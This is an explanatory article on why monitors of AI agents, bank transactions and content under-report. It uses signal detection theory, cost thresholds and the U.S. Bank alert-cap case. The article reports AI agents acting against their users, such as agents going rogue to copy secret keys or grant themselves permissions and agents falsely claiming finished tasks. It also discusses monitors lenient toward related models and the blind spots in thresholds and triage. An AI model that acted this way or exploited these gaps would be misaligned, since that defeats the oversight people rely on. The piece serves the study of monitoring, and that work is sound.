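# AI Monitors with Reasons to Under-Report

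## What does an AI monitor do, and what counts as under-reporting?

An AI monitor is an automated system that examines transactions, online content or the actions of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) and selects which cases to bring to someone's attention. Banks use monitors to look for fraud and money laundering, platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use them to watch their own agents. *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the purpose of monitoring AI systems as detecting worrying behaviour and then triggering automated safeguards or a human review. A monitor's operator is the organisation that deploys it, chooses its settings and pays for the review of its alerts.

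A monitor under-reports when it systematically flags fewer cases than the evidence available to it and the stated reporting standard call for. All monitors miss some cases, but missing a transfer is not under-reporting if the monitor never received the record of it. Staying silent about faint suspicions is under-reporting only if the standard requires reporting them. A monitor can under-report because the operator wants fewer alerts, because training penalized false alarms more than misses, or because its underlying model treats some actors more leniently.

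### One case, from input to report

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work to test monitors. In one transcript, a user splits a password theft into requests that look harmless individually. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

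Whether this gets reported depends on what the monitor reads and what it is asked to judge. A monitor that reads only the user's requests has little to go on, because the user wrote each one to look innocent. Pramod and colleagues also tested attacks in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for instance in an email it opens. On those attacks, monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless transcripts and 0.5 is chance.

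The monitor then gives the case a suspicion score, which in this set-up is the average of several readings by the model on a scale from 1 to 10. It raises an alert (or flag) when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the theft scores 6.5 at message 25. The monitor raises no alert unless a later message scores at least 7. A first flag at message 71 would be a report of sorts, but the data would already be gone.

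Operators often choose the threshold to fit the number of alerts their reviewers can handle. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, sets its thresholds using only harmless traffic, to meet a stated limit on false alarms. This is sound practice for a benchmark because it stops the designers from tuning the monitor to the test, but it also means that missed attacks don't affect the threshold. False alarms also add up across detectors. Seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10% of harmless cases, together sent 47% of them to review. An operator that adds detectors and keeps the total limit fixed has to make the individual detectors flag fewer cases.

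Some automatic triage usually takes place between the threshold and a human reader. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Triage saves money but can lose cases, as some banks found when software closed alerts that no analyst had read. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *StepShield*, using records of coding agents, some of which go rogue partway through a task, for example by copying secret keys to an outside address. An AI judge that read every step caught 95% of 108 rogue runs. In a cheaper version, fixed rules checked each step first and passed only the uncertain ones to the judge, which never received 74% of steps. This version caught 76% of the rogue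 runs. On balance, it missed about 21 more than the full version because the rules had already cleared the step that would have revealed them.

A case that survives triage reaches a reviewer, who may close it. If the reviewer keeps it open, someone has to decide whether to report it further. For a US bank, the last step is filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury. For an AI company, it may be disclosing an incident. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) ask both whether anyone would notice an agent that subverts its monitor and whether the company would disclose it appropriately. The password theft can drop out at any of these points, and the result looks the same from outside each time.

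### The basic rates

A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad cases it fails to flag. Its hit rate, which engineers call recall or detection, is the share of bad cases it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 cases are bad, a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 900 bad cases and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless cases, producing 9,990 false alarms. Of its 10,890 alerts, 900 are correct, so precision is about 8%, or roughly one real case in every twelve alerts.

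An operator with this monitor can raise precision by building one that distinguishes bad cases from harmless ones more reliably, or by requiring more evidence before the current monitor flags anything. The second option takes much less work.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, keeps these two apart. It assumes that every case yields some amount of evidence, that bad cases tend to yield more than harmless ones, and that the two distributions overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the place where the observer draws the line, measured from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

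d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(1%) is −2.33. A positive c means the observer is conservative. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) describes the trade-off in human perception, where people who adopt a stricter criterion raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer real signals.

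The monitor in the example has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. If d′ stays the same and the criterion becomes strict enough to lower the hit rate to 50%, z(false-alarm rate) must be about −3.6, because z(50%) is 0. That corresponds to a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.015%.

| Per 1,000,000 cases, 1,000 of them bad | Looser criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases caught | 900 | 500 |
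| Bad cases missed | 100 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 154 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 76% |
| d′ | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| c | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| Chance that a case right at the line is bad | 0.7% | 40% |

The monitor is no better at telling real cases from the rest, and it now misses five times as many, but managers who see only the alerts will think it has improved greatly. The queue has shrunk from 10,890 alerts to 654, and three out of four are now real. The 500 missed cases are among more than 999,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 2,000, and nobody normally opens those.

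Other common summary figures also improve. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, rises from 99.0% to 99.9%. F1, which averages precision and hit rate, rises from 0.15 to 0.60. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it shifts with the proportion of harmful cases in the test. They instead report the hit rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%. This makes monitors comparable, but a real operator could rarely tolerate that many false alarms. If 1,000 cases in a million are harmful, a monitor that caught all of them but also flagged a tenth of the harmless ones would have a precision of about 1%.

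The last row of the table shows the chance that the weakest flagged case is bad, which is 0.7% under the looser setting and 40% under the stricter one. The stricter monitor therefore does not flag cases that have a one-in-three chance of being bad. Whether this is under-reporting depends on the reporting standard as well as the rates. The monitor is correct if it is supposed to flag "whatever is more likely than not to be criminal", but it is probably under-reporting if it is supposed to flag "whatever gives reasonable grounds for suspicion". The stricter setting also spares reviewers about 25 false alarms for every extra bad case it misses, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the alerts are and how harmful the misses are.

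The exact figures depend on the assumption that the evidence from bad and harmless cases is equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which bad cases vary more. If their spread were a quarter wider, the same move from 90% to 50% detection would leave about 43 false alarms instead of 154. False alarms still fall, but calculations this far out in the tail of a bell curve are sensitive to such assumptions.

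### What a real monitor's figures look like

Felicia and colleagues ran their main test on 216 agent runs, half of them rogue, from incident templates they had not used to develop their detectors. The two AI judges in the table below use GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, small OpenAI models from 2025 that are now outdated. One of the other two monitors uses 847 text patterns, and the other uses 23 categories of behavioural rules. The hit rates and false-alarm rates come from *StepShield*, and the formulas above use them to give d′, c and the precision at a base rate of 0.1%.

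| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Precision at 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | −0.05 | 1.7% |
| o4-mini judge | 88% | 0.9% | 3.5 | 0.60 | 9% |
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.3 | −0.93 | 0.1% |
| Behavioural rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge, larger test set | 62% | 36.4% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

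The GPT-4.1-mini judge has a precision of 60% at the 8.1% base rate that Felicia and colleagues chose for their larger corpus. At 0.1%, the base rate of the million-case example, its precision would drop to about 2%, with nearly 56,000 false alarms for 954 correct alerts. An operator facing that many false alarms would have an obvious motive to tighten the criterion for raising an alert.

The o4-mini judge uses a stricter criterion than the GPT-4.1-mini judge. The two separate rogue from clean runs about equally well and differ mostly in c. Felicia and colleagues say the o4-mini judge flags a run only when highly confident, and recommend it where false alarms would cause serious problems. It missed about 13 of the 108 rogue runs, compared with 5 for the GPT-4.1-mini judge. With so few runs, the difference between a d′ of 3.3 and one of 3.5 is not meaningful, since a false-alarm rate of 0.9%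 is a single false alarm in 108 clean runs.

The last row covers a larger set of 1,278 runs, on which the GPT-4.1-mini judge kept almost exactly the same criterion but its discrimination fell sharply. Felicia and colleagues attribute the drop to how they made that set, which they think made the clean runs artificially hard to judge, and they treat the smaller set as the unbiased one. They may be right, but language models generated the runs in both sets. A monitor's d′ also depends on the mix of cases, and an operator has no guarantee that its own traffic resembles the easier set.

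### Four explanations of silence

If a monitor raises no alerts about a group of agents for a month, it may be because nothing happened. With a low base rate, that is often the true explanation. But a complete absence of alerts over heavy traffic is still informative, because even the stricter monitor in the worked example would raise about 154 false alarms in a million harmless cases. A monitor that raises none is either much better than that one or much stricter.

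Alternatively, the monitor may be unable to tell rogue runs from clean ones. The behavioural rules in *StepShield* flagged both at nearly the same rate, and they caught none of the runs in which an agent gave itself extra permissions or hijacked computing resources. Moving the threshold does not help, since it only changes how many cases the monitor flags at random. monika_j and Hobbhahn divide the problem into coverage (whether monitors are running wherever agents work) and capability (whether they would detect a rogue agent there).

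A high threshold is a different explanation, because the monitor can still tell bad cases from harmless ones, and lowering the threshold would catch many of the missed cases, along with some false alarms. The fourth possibility is that the monitor is lenient towards particular actors and flags them less readily than others on the same evidence. If half the bad cases come from a favoured group and the monitor catches 50% of those and 90% of the rest, the overall hit rate is 70%, and only a comparison between the groups shows the gap. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat trust in the monitor as a separate claim that a developer must prove, and they note that companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may be checking a closely related model.

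A monitor can under-report by setting a high threshold for alerts or by being lenient. A monitor that cannot tell whether behavior is a problem has a different defect, but the two are easy to confuse from a count of alerts alone.

### Where the reasons come from

The operator influences a monitor through its settings: the threshold, the false-alarm budget, the input and the triage rules. Training affects the scores themselves. If a developer penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, the model can learn to give doubtful cases lower scores. The monitor's criterion, which an outsider measures from hits and false alarms, then becomes stricter even though the threshold has not changed. The model may also have dispositions that no one chose for this job, such as a tendency to interpret an ambiguous action charitably when another AI system performed it.

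Other influences can move a criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesises that a long record of apparently careful work could make an AI overseer either worse at spotting errors (a change in d′) or more willing to reject sound work (a change in c).

A "reason" to under-report is anything that systematically makes a monitor report less, whether or not anyone intends it. If one manager raises a threshold so that five reviewers can clear their queue by Friday, and another raises it by the same amount to avoid awkward findings, both monitors miss the same 500 cases. Similarly, a high criterion (c) does not show that a model is hiding anything. When Felicia and colleagues swapped the model inside their judge, c moved from about zero to 0.6, and they had chosen neither value.

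## When is it reasonable to want fewer alerts?

Reading an alert takes time, which is wasted if the case turns out to be harmless. An operator therefore has to decide how suspicious a case must be to be worth reviewing. The answer depends on how bad a false alarm is (F) and how bad a miss is (M).

Suppose a case has probability p of being bad. Flagging it costs F if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)F. Leaving it alone costs M if it is bad, so the expected cost of silence is pM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to:

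p > F/(F + M)

M is the extra loss from missing a bad case rather than catching it, so if a correct alert also takes up an analyst's time, the value of that time is subtracted from M. The rule needs accurate probabilities. With a threshold of 20%, a monitor that assigns 10% to cases that are bad half the time will flag none of them. Developers can turn the rule into a reward for training a monitor.

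Suppose a false alarm costs $50. If a miss costs society $5,000, an alert is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. If the same miss costs the operator only $100, because victims bear the rest, the operator's threshold is 50/150, or about 33%.

### Private and public costs

The two thresholds lead to different decisions when a case has between a 1% and 33% chance of being bad. If the chance is 10%, flagging the case has an expected cost of $45 for both society and the operator. Not flagging it has an expected cost of $500 for society and $10 for the operator, so an operator that counts only its own losses will not flag it.

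In the earlier example of a million cases, the stricter criterion removed 9,836 false alarms and added 400 misses. At $50 each, the false alarms come to about $492,000. The extra misses cost the operator $40,000 and society $2 million. The operator therefore gains about $450,000 from a change that leaves society $1.5 million worse off. Society would benefit only if a miss cost it less than about $1,230. Alert caps such as U.S. Bank's can likewise save the bank money while leaving society worse off.

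Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, builds an economic model of money-laundering enforcement in which monitoring costs the bank money, while the benefit of prosecuting launderers goes to everyone else. There is some evidence that banks respond to this incentive. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dirty Money*, found that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. Yet US counties with stronger competition and less profitable banks produce more suspicious activity reports (SARs), because lax policies attract more suspicious activity. A high number of reports therefore does not prove that a bank reports readily.

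Fines can close the gap in principle. To raise the operator's M from $100 to $5,000, the expected fine for a miss has to be $4,900. If the authorities discover one miss in a hundred, the fine for each discovered miss has to be $490,000.

The operator's F can also be too low. A report on an innocent customer harms the customer and takes up the time of investigators whom the bank doesn't pay. Takáts mentions the case of Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, whom a bank wrongly reported for money laundering. An operator that ignores these effects may flag too much, particularly if it fears being fined for failing to report.

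### How heavy the burden is

The US Government Accountability Office examined what 11 banks spent in 2018 to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the law under which banks file SARs. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28% of compliance costs on average.

Those shares are modest, but very few alerts lead to an investigation or a report. One large community bank in GAO's review went through about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs, according to a summary by Napier AI, a software vendor. At a hypothetical $50 per alert, the review would cost $350,000, or nearly $39,000 for each report filed. By the cost rule, reviewing all the alerts makes sense only if missing one of those nine cases would have cost at least that much. Some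 of the lowest-ranked alerts were probably not worth reading, even from society's point of view.

Estimates of the work behind each filed suspicious activity report vary widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, in which banks put the work at 21.41 hours per report. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, had estimated 1.98 hours. Banks have an interest in a high figure, and the two numbers may not cover the same tasks.

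Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. A recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives a median override rate of 87% for these alerts, ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. At one academic medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut alert volume by 75%. Staff accepted the new alerts more readily, but that doesn't show that those alerts caught the same dangers.

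### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many useless alerts to stop attending to alerts in general. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a perfectly attentive doctor should override about 92% of them, so a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of the load that hospital software puts on nurses, likewise notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Evidence of alert fatigue has to show how often people dismiss true alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true alerts, and the drug-safety review cites research in which clinicians paid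 less attention to each alert when a patient encounter produced more of them.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether false alarms lead controllers to neglect true alerts in real operations. They used radar data around 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that these were true alerts or that controllers responded more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In a conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), they add that higher false-alert rates were not associated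 with more cases of aircraft actually getting too close.

This is good evidence that alert fatigue is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence about AI monitors, because controllers watch the aircraft themselves, whereas someone reviewing a bank transfer or an agent's log often learns of the case only from the alert. This difference may matter, because when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers in the study depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts.

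The false-alert rates were also low compared with those in banking. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. A finding from centres where about half the alerts were true may not apply to that system, or to a bank that files nine reports from 7,000 alerts.

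Reviewer fatigue would have to be severe before fewer alerts led to more bad cases being caught. In the million-case example, the looser criterion produces a long queue with 900 bad cases, and the stricter one produces a short queue with 500. Even if reviewers recognise every bad case in the short queue, they catch more from the long queue unless they recognise fewer than 56% of the bad cases in it. Fatigue that severe is possible, but an operator that cites it as a reason for wanting fewer alerts should measure it.

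### Fewer alerts from better ranking

An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by making the monitor better at ranking bad cases above harmless ones. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an AI agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. For example, an agent may tell an airline customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Advani compared AI judges with simple classifiers based on the frequency of words and word pairs, using 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families.

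The best judge separated false successes from sound runs with a score of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and a simple classifier scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as a sign of success, but agents that falsely claim success write such messages too. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, a monitor scoring 0.64 has to flag about 53% of sound runs to catch 72% of false successes. A monitor scoring 0.83 has to flag only about 22% to catch the same share, so better ranking removes more than half of the false alarms without adding misses.

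Advani also gives figures for a fixed review budget. When the classifier flags 5% of runs, it catches 51% of false successes. When it flags 10%, it catches 72%, and half of its alerts are correct. These rates are too good for a score of 0.83 and fit better with the 0.94 that the classifier scored when training and test runs could share tasks. The paper compares the 72% with 13% for the best judge, but this is unfair to the judge. The reported precision implies that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes.

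The classifier depends heavily on familiar vocabulary. Such classifiers scored 0.69 at best when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result shows that an operator may get too many alerts because the monitor ranks cases poorly rather than because its threshold is too loose.

Filters that screen a noisy detector's alerts are harder to assess, because they can only remove alerts. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 433 software-bug warnings, 328 false and 105 real, at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning. The best filter combines a language model with an analysis of whether the program could ever reach the suspected fault. Depending on the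 model, it removed 94–98% of the false warnings and kept 75–88% of the real bugs.

The filter missed more bugs than using no filter, but it did better than a cruder filter at both removing false warnings and keeping real bugs. With GPT-4o, a basic prompt removed only 45% of false warnings and kept 66% of real bugs, while the combined method removed 98% and kept 75%. Whether to use the filter depends on how the harm from missed bugs compares with the review time saved. With Claude Opus 4, it removed about 308 false warnings and lost about 13 bugs, which saves four to eight hours of review for every bug lost. Many companies would accept that for minor bugs but not for security holes. Switching from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-4o would remove about 13 more false warnings but lose about 14 more bugs, which makes sense only if reading a false warning is about as bad as missing a bug.

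Du and colleagues also tested an older tool, LineVul, which dismissed every warning as false. It caught no bugs, but its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the warnings were false.

Operators can also reduce F, the cost of a false alarm. Du and colleagues report that a written explanation from the language model cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. If a similar improvement cut F from $50 to $15, society's threshold in the earlier example would fall from 1% to 0.3% and the operator's from 33% to 13%, so both would have reason to flag more.

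### Crying wolf

Pressure to avoid misses can produce too many alerts. In Takáts's model, a bank handles a single transaction that may be money laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it receives a high or low signal that is correct with a known probability. It then decides whether to file a report, at some cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. The bank is not fined for reporting a harmless transaction.

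A bank that sees a low signal compares the cost of filing a report with the expected fine for not filing one. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the transaction is laundering despite the low signal and by the chance that the government proves it. If the fine is high enough, reporting is cheaper even when the bank thinks the transaction is almost certainly innocent. The bank then reports every transaction, so the government learns nothing from the reports about which ones are more likely to be laundering.

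As an example of Takáts's model, suppose 10% of transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring costs $10 and a report costs $50. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a high signal and 1.2% after a low one. Suppose also that, when reports are informative, the government finds it worthwhile to uncover 82% of the laundering among reported transactions and 2% among unreported ones.

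| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $1,300 | Does not monitor | 16% |
| About $10,600 to $205,000 | Monitors and reports only high signals | 74% |
| Above $205,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 16% |

In the model, the highest fines produce no more prosecutions than no fine at all, and the bank also pays for monitoring and reporting. For fines between $1,300 and $10,600, there is no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one course of action.

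Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to avoid false alarms. The fee matters most when reports are cheap. In this example, if a report cost less than about $1.40, any fine large enough to get the bank to monitor would also lead it to report everything. Takáts expected technology to make reports cheaper, and Thomson Reuters now warns that AI agents will cause a surge in SARs and add noise.

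The historical evidence fits the model only loosely. FinCEN's fines for failures to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed many more reports. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, called the problem "defensive filing". *Briefs*, a Risk.net news item, describes this as reporting activity that "really is not suspicious". FinCEN worried that banks saw more filing as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny". Money-laundering prosecutions fell, but they had peaked in 1999, three years before FinCEN began issuing these fines. The model may still be right, because other penalties had been rising since 1996. However, prosecution numbers also depend on what prosecutors choose to pursue.

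Several of the model's assumptions make the collapse look more sudden and complete than it would be in practice. If evidence were graded instead of a two-value signal, a bank afraid of misses would lower its threshold gradually, and its reports would gradually lose value. Limiting reports to yes or no exaggerates the collapse even more, because a real SAR describes the suspicion and a monitor can attach a probability to each alert, so investigators can read the strongest cases first. Even then, a bank that fears only misses has little reason to rate a weak suspicion honestly. The model also has only one transaction, so it leaves out the backlog created by too many reports, which would make over-reporting worse.

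The model also holds the amount of laundering fixed, although criminals may respond to the risk of detection. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) includes this response. In its model, a report leads to an expected sanction, so the deterrent is the difference between a guilty customer's chance of being reported and an innocent customer's, or the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the million-case example, that difference is 89 percentage points under the looser criterion and about 50 under the stricter one. Deterrence can therefore justify alerts that look wasteful when only convictions are counted, but it disappears if the bank reports everyone.

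Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues conclude from Italian data for 2009–2012 that false reports probably increased, misses fell, and bankers were likely to "cry wolf". They inferred the fall in misses from their model rather than observing it. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, reached a more favourable view of pressure on banks. They compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012–2013 with banks that were not inspected. Inspections led to more reports, mainly where supervisors followed up with some action, and the increase included both high-quality and poor reports. For the inspected banks, at least, more pressure brought out information they had not been reporting. The two findings are compatible because a banking system can send too many useless reports while some of its banks still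 hold back useful ones.

US authorities have recently moved towards fewer reports. Banks and other institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, a record, according to Thomson Reuters. In October of that year, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued guidance that, according to Ballard Spahr's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, clarifies when institutions must file. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025) reports that the guidance was meant to reduce unnecessary filings. The regulators' judgment is a better reason for a bank to file fewer reports than the bank's own review costs, because regulators are also responsible for the public's losses. But they have little data on which filings are unnecessary. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports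 are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped.

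## What happened when operators limited their own monitoring systems?

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, based the number of money-laundering alerts it examined largely on how many investigators it employed. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes the case in detail and quotes the bank's internal memos. The monitor was Searchspace, a commercial product that ran fixed rules, which the bank called queries, against transaction data.

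### U.S. Bank's alert caps

The bank configured Searchspace to produce a set number of alerts each month. It ran 22 queries and capped the six that generated the most alerts. Under a cap, the amount of evidence needed for an alert changes with the number of transactions that fit the query. Suppose a query is capped at 1,000 alerts a month. If 2,000 transactions fit its pattern, investigators see the top half. If crime doubles and 4,000 fit, they see only the top quarter, but the monthly count stays at 1,000, so a manager watching that count could not tell that anything had changed.

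The bank also stopped its queries from triggering a second alert on an account within 90 days of the first, however suspicious the later activity was and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. Some rule of this kind is reasonable because duplicate alerts waste time, but this one blocked new alerts on accounts that had already looked suspicious. An account that triggered an alert on 1 March over a small cash deposit could send large wires abroad until the end of May without triggering another. A limited review of three queries in 2013 concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

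Other alerts did come through, but the bank reviewed almost none of them. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice. The bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 anti-money-laundering investigators. It still had 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Competitors were hiring investigators away because the bank paid less than the market rate. In December 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering programme wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47% rise in alerts. If the team had only just been keeping up, it would be able to handle about two-thirds of the new total. Another employee noted that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

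### Testing below the threshold

From 2007, U.S. Bank used below-threshold testing to check how much suspicious activity its caps were causing it to miss. Investigators took a sample of cases that had fallen just short of an alert and worked them as if they were alerts. If many of these cases are reportable, the limit is too strict. In November 2011 the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a SAR. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), gives a range from more than 25% to as much as 80%.

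Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more of these cases. Instead, the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank did this because the tests showed it was failing to address a continuing problem. FinCEN also objected that the bank's internal explanation ignored what managers had already written about the caps. In the 2009 memo, for example, they had warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the test results called for more alerts.

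The 50% figure is the share of sampled, unflagged cases that turned out to be reportable. It is not the share of all reportable cases that went unflagged, which the tests could not measure because they covered only a narrow band below the limit.

Suppose a monitor's alerts lead to 3,000 SARs, and 1,000 more cases sit in the band just below the limit. Investigators sample 200 of those and find that 100 are reportable, so the band probably contains about 500 missed cases. The test yields 50% whatever lies below the band, but the monitor's miss rate depends on those lower cases. If none of them are reportable, the monitor has missed 500 of 3,500 reportable cases, or 14%. If there are 20,000 of them and a tenth are reportable, it has missed 2,500 of 5,500, or 45%.

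The yield shows roughly where the bank had set its threshold. Under the cost rule, ignoring a case with a 50% chance of being reportable makes sense only if an unnecessary review is at least as bad as a missed report. Even the strict criterion in the million-case example flagged cases with a 40% chance of being bad.

A SAR records a suspicion, so the tests do not show that half of those transactions were criminal. But the law requires a bank to report transactions of at least $5,000 that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious. By that standard U.S. Bank was clearly under-reporting, and its own investigators had measured it.

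An outside consultant found something similar in about 2014. It sampled 68 accounts that queries had picked out in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and judged 26 of them (38%) to be "productive or potentially productive". The sample was small, and the label covered any account whose unusual activity the consultant could not reasonably explain. That standard may differ from the bank's own standard for filing.

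### What the look-back found

The bank eventually reviewed old transactions, including 1.7 billion in ordinary deposit accounts, to find what it had failed to report. The reviews produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering more than $700 million.

| Subject of the look-back | Period covered | Late SARs | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
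| Queries, reviewed separately | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Transfers through a money transmitter | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vaults | Two periods between May 2014 and April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs, the sum of the first two rows, to alert suppression. But the 541 in the second row come from a period that began more than a year after the monthly alert caps ended, so 987 is the safer count of late SARs attributable to the caps. That count is incomplete because the reviews covered only part of the time the caps were in place.

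The 431 SARs in the third row have a different cause. The bank let non-customers send money from its branches through Western Union but never fed those transfers into Searchspace, so the software could not have flagged them. The bank knew about this gap. Its employees referred suspicious transfers for review, but its anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the referrals until June 2013.

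The U.S. Attorney's Office gives the exact number of new alerts as 24,179, so there was about one SAR for every 11 alerts. This rate of about 9% is far below the 50% in the bank's tests, partly because the look-back reached well beyond the narrow band under the limit and partly because one SAR can cover several alerts. Applying the 50% rate to all the suppressed alerts would have greatly overestimated the number of missing SARs.

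Still, one in 11 is a high rate. The community bank in GAO's review filed about one SAR for every 780 alerts, so the alerts U.S. Bank never looked at were much more likely to warrant a SAR than those the smaller bank reviewed.

The caps probably saved a lot of work. At the banking industry's estimate of 21.41 hours per report, 2,121 SARs would take about 45,000 hours, or a year's work for some 23 people. That is most of the bank's investigators. At FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours per report, the same SARs would take two people a year.

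### Why the bank kept the caps

FinCEN found that U.S. Bank kept the caps because they let it hire fewer people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Bank officials then hid the caps from the OCC. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive in which they described the caps as manipulating the system's output, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme called it an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the regulator.

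The legal finding that the bank acted "willfully" is limited evidence that it acted deliberately. In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, the word also covers reckless disregard and wilful blindness, and the government need not show a bad motive. The memos and the bank's admissions are better evidence. In return for a two-year deferral of criminal charges, the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed that the prosecutors' statement of facts was accurate.

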